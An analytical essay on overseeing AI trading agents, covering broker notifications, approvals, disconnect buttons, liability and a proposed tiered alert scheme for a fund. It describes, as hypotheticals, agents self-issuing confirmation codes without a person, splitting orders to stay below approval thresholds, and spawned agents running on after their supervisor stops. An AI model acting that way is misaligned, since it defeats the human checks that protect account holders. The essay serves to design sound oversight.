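Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading in May and promised customers a push notification for every trade an agent made, a live list of the agent's activity and a button to disconnect it. These features help customers keep track of an agent that is working properly, but they are much less useful when something goes wrong, because the notification is the same for a good trade and a bad one.

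One of Robinhood's suggested instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by at least 2% in a day. The customer probably means one purchase on each such day. Suppose the agent checks the price every minute and buys whenever the share is down by at least 2%. If the share stayed down that much from 10 a.m. until the market closed at 4 p.m., the agent would make 360 purchases, worth $36,000. With only $5,000 in its account, it would run out of money after 50 minutes.

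The first notification in this example is correct. The second is the first sign of trouble, but like the one before it, it reports an ordinary $100 purchase, and it is sent as an information alert even though the event is urgent. A message such as "five purchases of the same share in five minutes", sent with a button to suspend trading, would make the problem obvious. A limit of one purchase a day would prevent it.

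The timing in this hypothetical example is realistic. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its built-in agent before release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. With approvals off, a task could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. The terms for customers may differ.

Notifying people of every trade also reduces precision to the base rate of harmful trades. If one trade in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.1% of notifications point to a problem, compared with about 4% of the payments detector's alerts.

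A system that reports only trades can also miss a problem entirely. Suppose a customer has an order to sell a share if it falls to $50, and the agent cancels the order by mistake. The customer's risk rises, but no trade has taken place, so the system sends no notification. According to Inskip, the broker tastytrade warns of this danger because its agent connection requires a trial run before placing an order but not before cancelling one.

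Alerts may also fail to arrive. In a disclosure about a different feature, *Device approvals*, Robinhood warns that it cannot always guarantee push notifications. Under the employee agreement, a notice counted as received as soon as Robinhood sent it, whether or not the tester opened it. That may settle whether notice was legally given, but a customer whose phone is switched off still won't see the alert. A trading firm could escalate an unanswered alert to a colleague, but a private investor usually has none.

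Robinhood's credit card for agents offers more useful settings. Customers can ask for notifications only above a chosen amount and can cap monthly spending, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose the threshold is $100, the cap is $500 and the agent keeps repeating a $60 purchase. The customer gets no notification, but the cap stops the agent after eight purchases, at $480. The cap protects better here because it applies to total spending, while the notification threshold applies to each purchase separately.

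### Stopping an agent

A customer who quickly disconnects an agent may still not stop all of its orders. In Robinhood's employee test, disconnecting the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. Inskip found the same weakness in Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading, where revoking an agent's access leaves pending and partly filled orders in place and the customer has to cancel them separately.

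By contrast, the EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. A customer who presses "disconnect" in a panic probably expects it to cancel the agent's open orders immediately too. Brokers could come closer to that by asking, on the same screen, whether to cancel them. They should ask rather than cancel automatically, because one of them might protect the customer against a fall in price.

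Public's customers have a heavier burden. The broker will not tell them in advance that a trade is coming, but they must review completed trades promptly and take "immediate action" to limit losses, much like an on-call officer. Customers can include alerts in a plan, such as one for whenever the account falls by 5% in a day, but they are unlikely to have set up an alert for a problem they did not foresee.

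### Whether an approval is really human

An approval protects a customer only if the agent cannot give it itself. tastytrade's system makes a trial run of an order, then issues a confirmation code that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order. An agent therefore can't use the code from a one-share trial to submit an order for a thousand shares. But the agent can request and use the code without involving a person. According to Inskip, tastytrade acknowledges that the code does not show that a person agreed to the trade.

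Warnings can also reach the agent without reaching the customer. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that the agent can call to simulate an order and receive warnings before the trade. In its launch announcement, Robinhood promises that agents will preview orders with customers "when appropriate", which leaves open what happens when a customer has told the agent to trade without asking. The hosted version of Webull avoids this problem by moving the confirmation to Webull's own app.

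Inskip's trial with Interactive Brokers shows the kind of detail a person may have to notice. She expected USO, a fund that tracks the oil price, to rise from about $128 to $140 within two weeks, and asked Claude to design an options trade. Claude compared a version expiring on 14 August, at about $2.77 per share, with one expiring on 21 August, at about $2.79. Claude chose the later one partly because it offered an extra week at no extra cost.

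That reasoning was wrong for Inskip's forecast. If USO reached $140 on 13 August, the version expiring first would be worth about $8.30 and the other about $6.30. After subtracting the cost, the profit would be roughly $5.53 or $3.51 per share, so Claude's choice would have given up more than a third of the profit. (Claude's other reason, that the later options were easier to trade, was sound.)

Inskip noticed the error because she understood how the options would behave. Nothing in the draft order looked wrong, and many customers would probably have approved it. Her case shows why an approval button is a weak safeguard when the customer can't evaluate the product, although one trade isn't enough to tell how often agents make such mistakes. A broker could limit agents to simpler assets until the customer has some experience with complex ones.

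### Repeated approvals and the ten-trade trial

People may also stop reading requests they nearly always approve. Traders at Citigroup had grown used to overriding pop-ups, and some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts when reviewing a coding agent's work. A broker's customer has more reason to be careful than either group because their own money is at stake. But they have less training than a trader and often no independent way to test whether the agent got it right.

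Before a customer can use Autonomous Trading, Interactive Brokers requires at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, which the agent drafts and the customer approves one by one. This gives the customer some practice but is a weak test of the agent. If 5% of its drafts contained a serious mistake, the chance of seeing no mistakes in ten independent drafts would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten correct drafts would not rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate as high as 26%.

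The requirement for approved trades is a weaker test of the customer. Someone who approves ten drafts in a row without looking can qualify, and may do so sooner than someone who reads every draft, because the requirement counts approvals. A broker could learn more by including a draft with an obvious error, such as an order for 100 times the usual amount, and seeing whether the customer rejects it. The broker would have to make sure that the test order could not reach the market.

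Approvals also take time. If a customer values their time at $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check a trade, each check costs $1. Suppose a check could prevent a loss of 5% of the order's value. Reviewing a $100 order would then save at most $5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious mistake is above 20%. For a $10,000 order, the avoidable loss is $500, and the review is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%.

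A setting that requires approval for either every order or none fits few customers well. If an agent makes 400 trades a month and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. If approval were required only above a certain order size, and 20 trades exceeded it, checking those would take 40 minutes. An agent could avoid this threshold, deliberately or not, by splitting a $10,000 purchase into a hundred small ones, so the broker would have to count related orders together.

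### Who bears the loss

The brokers' terms put most of the risk on customers. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or monitor outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders these agents place. Its launch announcement offers a support team that can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. The comparison could help a customer whose agent misread an instruction, but it does not oblige Robinhood to repay the loss.

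Public's agreement makes customers responsible for losses from their instructions, including losses on trades triggered by incorrect outside data. It also limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid no fees might therefore recover nothing, although the limit applies only as far as the law permits.

In June, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) argued that the brokers' disclaimers left it uncertain who was legally responsible when an agent traded. This uncertainty also affects the quality of alerts, because a broker that had to share the losses would have a stronger financial reason to distinguish the second $100 purchase in a minute from the first one that day. Brokers can reasonably reply that they don't choose the customer's AI model or write its instructions, but they do control the account's limits, notifications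 and cancel button, which work the same way whichever model the customer connects.

### What supervisors require

The Financial Stability Board's practices are guidance for financial institutions and are not legally binding. The risk-based approval triggers in the final version are more practical than having a person approve every action, provided the firm chooses triggers that catch the costly mistakes.

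The EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading are binding, but they set a time limit only for the software that raises alerts, not for the staff who receive them. They apply to investment firms, so they do not require a private customer to monitor an agent at home.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

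In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud and does not list trading or paying suppliers. Article 14 would therefore probably cover an agent that decides whether to grant someone a loan, but not one that trades shares for them. The duties will be binding on high-risk systems but do not apply yet.

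Article 14 does not divide alerts into tiers, set a response time or require a drill to test whether the overseer responds. A lender could give a trained employee a stop button without knowing whether they would press it at night. Some flexibility makes sense, because stopping a runaway trading program is much more urgent than reviewing a loan decision.

### Can human review keep pace?

Robinhood itself warns customers that an agent's strategies may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. An agent that trades every minute can make 390 trades in a regular US trading day of six and a half hours. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take more than two hours in total, with an interruption every minute. Few people would do this carefully for a week, and a customer with a job could hardly do it at all.

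Inskip prefers approval despite the delay, because a rejected draft costs nothing while a completed trade may cost a lot. Her argument is strong for large trades that a customer has time to consider. But delay can also cost money. Her draft at Interactive Brokers remained available for seven days, and the price could have moved a long way before she submitted it. Requiring approval would effectively ban strategies that depend on acting within seconds, though that may be the right choice for most private investors.

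The disagreement over approvals and notifications is limited, because different actions need different treatment. Nobody has to approve a routine $100 purchase if the account holds little money and the broker limits the number of purchases a day. A person should approve a transfer to a new recipient, a much larger order than usual or an increase in the agent's own limits, since these are rare and can do lasting harm. The choice is difficult when an agent's ordinary trades are both large and fast, because approval would be too slow and a notification would come too late. The owner then has to reduce the size or speed of the trades before the agent starts.

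## A three-tier alert scheme for an AI-managed portfolio

A private customer whose agent misbehaves usually has nobody to pass an alert to, but a fund can divide the work among on-call staff, an investment committee and its members, as long as everyone knows beforehand which alerts are theirs. Aviation and the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, have decades of experience with this problem. Their rules and some recent proposals for AI agents cover most of what a fund would need. The scheme below combines these sources and has not been tested.

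### Alert levels in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ranks alerts on an airliner's flight deck by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must respond. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), in force since 2011, sets three levels:

| Aviation level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Nearest tier for a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Urgent |
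| Caution | Immediately | Later | Warning |
| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Warning or information |

An aviation "warning" corresponds to an urgent alert at a fund, so the names are easy to confuse. The middle levels, a "caution" in aviation and a "warning" at a fund, also differ in timing. Pilots are already in the cockpit, so an immediate caution disrupts them little. Waking an analyst at 3 a.m. about something she can decide on Tuesday is much more disruptive, so a fund's warnings should usually wait for working hours.

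Aviation warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. The crew can silence them, but any control that suppresses a faulty alert must be hard to use by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. A fund could similarly require a reason and an expiry date before anyone mutes a rule, and list all muted rules on the main screen. TD Bank "paused" a scenario that monitored business cash deposits, and it stayed off for at least ten years.

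For the most time-critical dangers, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) recommends a distinct tone or voice message, such as "Pull up", for each condition, so that pilots don't have to look elsewhere to find out what is wrong. The first line of a fund's urgent alert should state the problem just as directly, with a message such as "Agent stopped buying: prices frozen since 10:02."

### Alarm rates in the process industry

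Plant operators watch far more equipment than pilots do, and their industry has set targets for how many alarms one person should receive. The main documents are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide known as EEMUA 191. ISA notes that the International Electrotechnical Commission also adopted ISA-18.2. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) points out that a firm cannot claim to comply with EEMUA 191 because the guide contains no mandatory requirements.

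The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together targets from these documents:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | About 1 every 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Below 1% |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

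One alarm every ten minutes comes to about 150 a day. *Chemical Engineering* calls about 300 a day the "maximum manageable". At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. During one incident they received 8,500.

These rates are much too high for an on-call analyst. They are meant for an operator on shift in a control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to recalibrate them. If an analyst received 144 alerts a day and 5% were urgent, her phone would ring seven times a day, two or three of them at night. A low rate isn't enough if most of the alerts are false. The payments agent described earlier raised only seven alerts a day, but 96% were false.

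The shares are more useful, because firms tend to mark too many alarms as important. Hills found in a university dissertation that plants gave alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standard recommends. If the recommended share was 5%, the plants marked 25–30% of their alarms as high priority.

A fund could manipulate these percentages by counting routine records. Suppose it has 20 urgent alerts and 20 warnings in a quarter, so half of its alerts are urgent. If it also counts 360 notices of ordinary trades, the urgent share falls to 5%, even though the analyst still receives 20 urgent alerts. ABB says normal events, such as a pump stopping when it should, are not alarms. The fund should therefore leave its information tier out of the calculation.

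Reducing alarms may also improve results. ABB describes an Egyptian gas plant where a redesign cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes, while shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. This is weak evidence because ABB sells such redesigns and the example has no comparison plant.

### Proposals for overseeing AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, proposes setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. If alerts exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Suppose an analyst has four hours a day for alerts and each takes 30 minutes. When a ninth alert arrives, the agent should slow down, since the analyst would otherwise have to rush. Most firms probably let the queue grow instead.

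Reid and colleagues also recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review novel, irreversible or high-impact ones. Their "three tiers" refer to whether one organisation, several organisations or nobody governs the agents, not to alert levels.

Another proposal, *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), puts AI reviewers between the agent and the human, in three tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The system did better than the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. Removing the first tier reduced performance the most, which suggests that a fund shouldn't use its cheapest model for the first review.

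The system often escalated cases to a human even when its AI reviewers were more than 90% confident, mostly in cases it rated high or critical risk. A fund could likewise escalate alerts based on the stakes as well as the agent's uncertainty. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%. The benchmarks tested judgement on written cases, so they don't show whether a tired analyst would answer the phone when an alert comes in.

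### The routing table

In this example, an AI agent trades around the clock for a $50 million fund that holds shares, bonds and some ether. An analyst and a deputy are on call, a five-person investment committee sets the limits, and the members who own the fund vote on its mandate.

| | Urgent | Warning | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A loss could grow within minutes, or a price feed, limit or monitor has failed | A holding reaches 90% of a limit that the order system enforces | A planned action finishes within its limits |
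| **Automatic action** | Cancel open orders that add risk and block new ones | Block further purchases of that holding until the analyst decides | Record it and continue |
| **First recipient** | Analyst and deputy, by phone at the same time | Analyst, by message | Analyst, in a weekly summary |
| **Time to acknowledge** | 10 minutes | 4 working hours, with a decision within 2 working days | None |
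| **Next recipient if nobody answers** | All five committee members, by phone | Deputy, then the committee chair | Deputy, if nobody opens the summary within a week |
| **Who may resume trading** | Analyst or deputy, together with one committee member | Analyst, within the limit | Trading never stopped |

The order system carries out the automatic actions, because a faulty agent may fail to stop itself. It also has to stop any other agents that the faulty agent has started, because Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after their supervisor shuts down.

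The times and the 90% trigger are judgements, and a fund would need to adjust them to its own markets. The last row is easier to defend. It lets one person keep the agent stopped but requires two people to restart it after an urgent alert, because a needless delay usually does less harm than restarting a faulty agent.

### Three events

**A stale price feed (urgent).** The agent is allowed to buy up to $2 million of a company's shares while they cost less than $40 each. At 10:02 the price feed freezes at $39.80, and the real price soon rises to $43. The agent keeps buying $100,000 of shares a minute. After 30 seconds, the order system finds that a second supplier's prices differ, cancels the agent's open purchases and raises an urgent alert.

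By then the agent has spent $50,000 and paid at most about $3,500 more than at $40 a share. If the system had waited ten minutes for someone to answer, the agent would have spent $1 million and overpaid by up to $70,000. The automatic stop prevents most of the loss and gives the people who answer time to find the cause. A maximum price of $40 on every order would have prevented the whole loss.

The analyst acknowledges the alert at 10:09. She confirms the fault with the supplier, lists every purchase since 10:02 and calls a committee member, who agrees to a restart. The system shouldn't restart by itself when prices begin moving again. Similarly, the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Control systems* says that automatic shutdowns in industrial plants should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

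The second price source is essential because if the monitor had used the frozen feed too, it would have had nothing to compare it with. The FAA advises aircraft designers to look for any single failure that could disable both a system and its alert. With three independent feeds, the software could usually identify the faulty one and continue with the other two, so losing one feed might only need a warning.

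**A holding at 9% of the fund (warning).** The limit for a single share is 10%, and the holding is worth $4.5 million. The order system would refuse any purchase that took the holding above the limit, so the alert can wait until the analyst starts work. She could leave the holding alone, let the agent buy a little more or tell it to sell some.

Even when purchases are blocked, the holding's share of the fund can still rise. If its price rose by 12.3% and nothing else changed, the holding would reach 10% of the fund. The alert should therefore show the analyst the 12.3% figure and the date of the company's next results.

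The system also has to avoid sending the same warning repeatedly as the holding moves between 8.9% and 9.1%. Engineers call this a chattering alarm. One solution is to raise the warning at 9% and clear it only when the holding falls below 8.5%.

**A planned rebalance (information).** The committee has told the agent to cut shares from 62% of the fund to 60% at the end of the quarter. The agent sells $1 million of shares and buys bonds. The weekly summary shows the planned and actual amounts side by side. If the agent had sold $1.2 million, the difference would have raised a warning, even if the sale broke no portfolio limit.

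### How likely somebody is to answer

Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering an urgent call within ten minutes, independently of the others. Calling the analyst and the deputy at the same time gives an 84% chance that at least one answers within ten minutes, because the chance that neither does is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Calling the deputy only after the analyst has failed to answer for ten minutes gives a 60% chance of a response within the first ten minutes and an 84% chance within twenty.

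A fund might instead require five of nine elected signers to approve a stop. The chance of getting at least five answers is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. The result is about 73%. The signers are therefore slightly less likely to respond in time than the two staff, although there are more than four times as many of them.

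Both figures are probably too high, because people's responses aren't independent. They sleep at similar times, go away on the same holidays and may use the same phone network. Suppose that half of all urgent alerts arrive by day, when each person answers 90% of the time, and half at night, when each answers 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the results change:

| Who must answer | If responses are independent | With day and night | At night |
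|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or deputy | 84% | 75% | 51% |
| Any one committee member | 99% | 92% | 83% |
| Three of five committee members | 68% | 58% | 16% |
| Five of nine signers | 73% | 55% | 10% |

A quorum is much harder to reach at night because several people must be awake at once. Choosing signers in different time zones would help, as long as they don't all rely on the same messaging service.

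Some shared failures affect a quorum less. If an outage stopped everyone from answering 20% of the time and each person answered 75% of calls otherwise, the average would again be 60%. At least one of the two staff would answer 75% of the time, while the five-of-nine quorum would be met 76% of the time, slightly more often than before. But if the original 60% came from drills held while the phones were working, the outage would reduce both figures calculated for independent responses by a fifth, to 67% for the two staff and 59% for the quorum.

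A probability of 0.6 is more pessimistic than the figures from industry, but those figures are for operators who are usually at work in front of their screens. HSE says that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and that a failure rate of one in a hundred may be possible with exceptional care. Atkinson questioned the one-in-ten figure even for these operators.

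Whoever answers the phone may also make the wrong decision. If that happens one time in ten, the two staff respond correctly about 76% of the time (0.84 × 0.9), and roughly one urgent problem in four would still go unsolved during the first ten minutes. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says a plant that relies on an alarm and a human response to reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten must meet the standards for safety systems. The fund's two on-call staff reduce the risk by a factor of only about four, which is another reason to stop the purchases automatically.

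### When pausing is the wrong default

Some machines are safe once they are switched off, but others need continued action to stay safe. HSE gives the example of a process that needs emergency cooling. A leveraged position is similar because the danger can grow while the agent does nothing.

Suppose the fund has borrowed $3 million against $5 million of ether, and the lender can liquidate the ether once the loan exceeds 80% of the ether's value. The ether then falls by 20% to $4 million, so the loan is now 75% of its value. If a price alert stops everything the agent does, a further fall of 6.25% will trigger liquidation. If the agent can still repay $500,000 from the fund's cash, ether would have to fall by almost another 22% to trigger it.

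The automatic action should therefore block orders that add risk but allow a short list of protective actions. These might include repaying a loan, adding collateral and completing the second half of a paired trade, which Citigroup's desk failed to do in 2018.

Protective actions can also go wrong. If a false price makes ether appear to collapse, the agent might use all the fund's cash to repay a loan that was never in danger. The committee can limit this risk by capping emergency repayments at, say, $500,000 a day and letting conventional software make them. A simpler solution is to borrow less, so that the position can survive a night without any action.

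### When a warning should become urgent

The FAA notes that an alert may need to move to a higher level depending on the phase of flight. A fund has similar phases. A holding at 9% is more worrying an hour before the company publishes its results than on a quiet day. The analyst might have two days to decide on the quiet day, but only 30 minutes before the results.

Warnings should also go to the deputy and then the chair if nobody decides on them in time. A missed deadline doesn't make the loss grow faster, so this escalation shouldn't wake anybody. A warning becomes urgent only when the existing limits may no longer contain the risk.

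Two warnings that might each wait until morning can be urgent together. Suppose one is that a holding has reached 9%, and the other is that the service enforcing the 10% limit is responding slowly. The first is safe to leave overnight only if the limit is reliably enforced, and the slow service puts that in doubt.

Counting warnings would be a poor way to detect such combinations. One broken feed might raise five warnings about five shares, while two unrelated warnings that are dangerous together would never reach a threshold of three. The FAA allows designers to merge several alerts with one cause into a single higher-level alert. The fund should do the same, and should list in advance the combinations that matter. The list will be incomplete, so the analyst must also be able to declare any warning urgent.

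### What the committee and the community decide

The committee's main job is to set the agent's rules, since it can rarely meet before an urgent problem is over. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that investment committees should approve an agent's limits and escalation triggers the way they approve the fund's investment policy. It suggests a standing agenda covering how often the agent operates close to its limits, where people have overridden it or escalated a problem, and how its behaviour changes with the market. It also recommends regular "agent challenge" sessions, in which the committee works through scenarios where the agent might fail.

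The article warns of "governance drift", in which a firm gradually gives an agent more freedom without improving its oversight. For example, someone may widen a limit to reduce overrides and never tighten it again. According to the article, the investment firm Two Sigma paid $90 million to settle with the SEC after a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

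A division of powers like this one would make such drift harder:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent stopped | Any on-call analyst or committee member |
| Restart it after an urgent alert | One on-call analyst and one committee member |
| Raise a limit for up to 30 days | Three of five committee members |
| Raise a limit permanently, allow borrowing or change the mandate | A vote of the members |

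A temporary increase should end automatically unless the committee decides to extend it. Each committee decision about a warning also needs an owner, a deadline and a fallback, which Credit Suisse's committee failed to set at its first meeting on Archegos.

The community should not receive live alerts. By the time members had discussed one, it would probably be too late to act, as it was for Aave's token holders on 18 April. Outsiders who learned that the agent was about to sell could also trade ahead of it. Members could instead get a monthly report, published after a two-week delay, with the number of alerts in each tier, the response times, the limits that changed and who approved each change.

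Members also need enough information to decide how much freedom the agent should have. Gong argues for increasing the number of actions an agent can safely take, rather than maximising its autonomy. Members could grant one new power at a time, such as borrowing up to $1 million, and ask the committee for a year of results before granting another.

### Testing with planted alerts

Reid and colleagues recommend mixing synthetic failures, known-bad outputs and replays of near misses into a reviewer's real cases. This is the only way for the fund to replace the assumed 60% response rate with a measured one before an emergency.

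Call drills measure whether people answer. The system phones the analyst and deputy at random times, including nights and weekends, and records how long they take to acknowledge. Only one committee member knows the schedule. If somebody answered 10 of 12 drills in a year of monthly drills, the response rate would be 83%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. After four years, with 40 answers out of 48, the range would narrow to about 70% to 91%.

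More drills would give a better estimate but wake people more often. They could also change how staff respond to alerts. Suppose the fund has 24 urgent alerts a year, of which three are real. Adding 12 drills raises the share worth answering, counting the drills, from 12.5% to about 42%, which may encourage people to respond. But one alert in three would then be a drill, and staff might start to assume that the next one is too. A drill should therefore look identical to a real alert until staff have acknowledged it and said what they would do.

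**Judgement tests** measure whether people make the right decision. The fund might ask an experienced analyst to study 20 old warnings without time pressure, then slip some of them into the on-call analyst's queue during a busy week. Reid and colleagues point out that comparing the two sets of answers shows which known failures the oversight system is missing. A warning that only the unhurried analyst got right suggests a problem with workload or the information in the alert.

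The tests must not cause real trades or hide a real problem. The system should send any order placed in response to a test alert to a simulator, and end the test immediately if a real urgent alert arrives. When staff fail a test, the firm should first ask them what got in their way, because the cause may be a phone setting or a confusing message.

A third test checks whether anybody notices when the monitoring system stops reporting. The system could send a short "working normally" message every morning, and a committee member could occasionally withhold it. If nobody asked about the missing message, the fund would probably also miss a real monitoring failure, as Citigroup did when its duplicate-order control was disabled.

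### Three objections

The system will sometimes stop the agent needlessly, but a false stop can be cheap. Suppose one costs the fund $1,000 in staff time and delayed trades, while a timely stop saves $70,000, as in the example of the stale feed. Stopping is then worthwhile if there is at least one real alert for every 70 false ones. But false stops tend to come in turbulent markets, when price feeds lag and delays cost more. If each false stop cost $20,000, there would have to be at least two real alerts for every seven false ones.

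The fund can limit the harm from a false stop by halting trades in one share instead of the whole portfolio. It should also find the few rules that cause most of the false stops. The IChemE Safety Centre calls alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily "bad actors", and says fixing them brings a large improvement for relatively little effort. A rule that has caused three false stops in a month should go to the committee for repair.

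**Outsiders could trigger alerts on purpose.** Anyone can send tokens to a public blockchain address. If each unknown token raised its own alert, an attacker could send 500 and hide a real theft among the alerts. Grouping alerts by source would reduce those 500 to one line. An attacker might also push up the price of a rarely traded share to make the agent stop buying it.

The fund can't prevent all of this, but it can choose automatic actions that are hard to exploit. Blocking a purchase makes the fund miss an opportunity but usually gives the attacker little. Automatically selling $500,000 of a share whenever it reached 10% of the portfolio would be riskier, because a trader who knew the rule could sell first and buy the shares back at a lower price. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make both tricks harder, but members would then need an independent reviewer to check the thresholds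 for them.

The hardest objection to answer is that important facts will get lost in the information tier. Suppose the agent slowly builds up holdings in five chip makers until each is 6% of the fund. No holding comes near the 9% trigger, and the weekly summary lists every purchase as routine. Together the five holdings are worth $15 million, so a 40% fall in the industry would cost the fund $6 million, or 12% of its value.

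A limit on each industry would catch this particular problem. The summary should also begin with the biggest changes since the previous week, grouped by industry, country and lender, because few people will notice a pattern in a list of 200 trades. HSE similarly says that industrial plants that log minor faults instead of raising alarms may need a separate system for assessing which ones matter.

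A summary can't group trades by a risk that nobody has thought of. For example, the five companies might be in different industries but depend on the same supplier. Once a quarter, the analyst could read a random sample of the agent's trades in full, without the summary, and ask what would make them all lose money at once.
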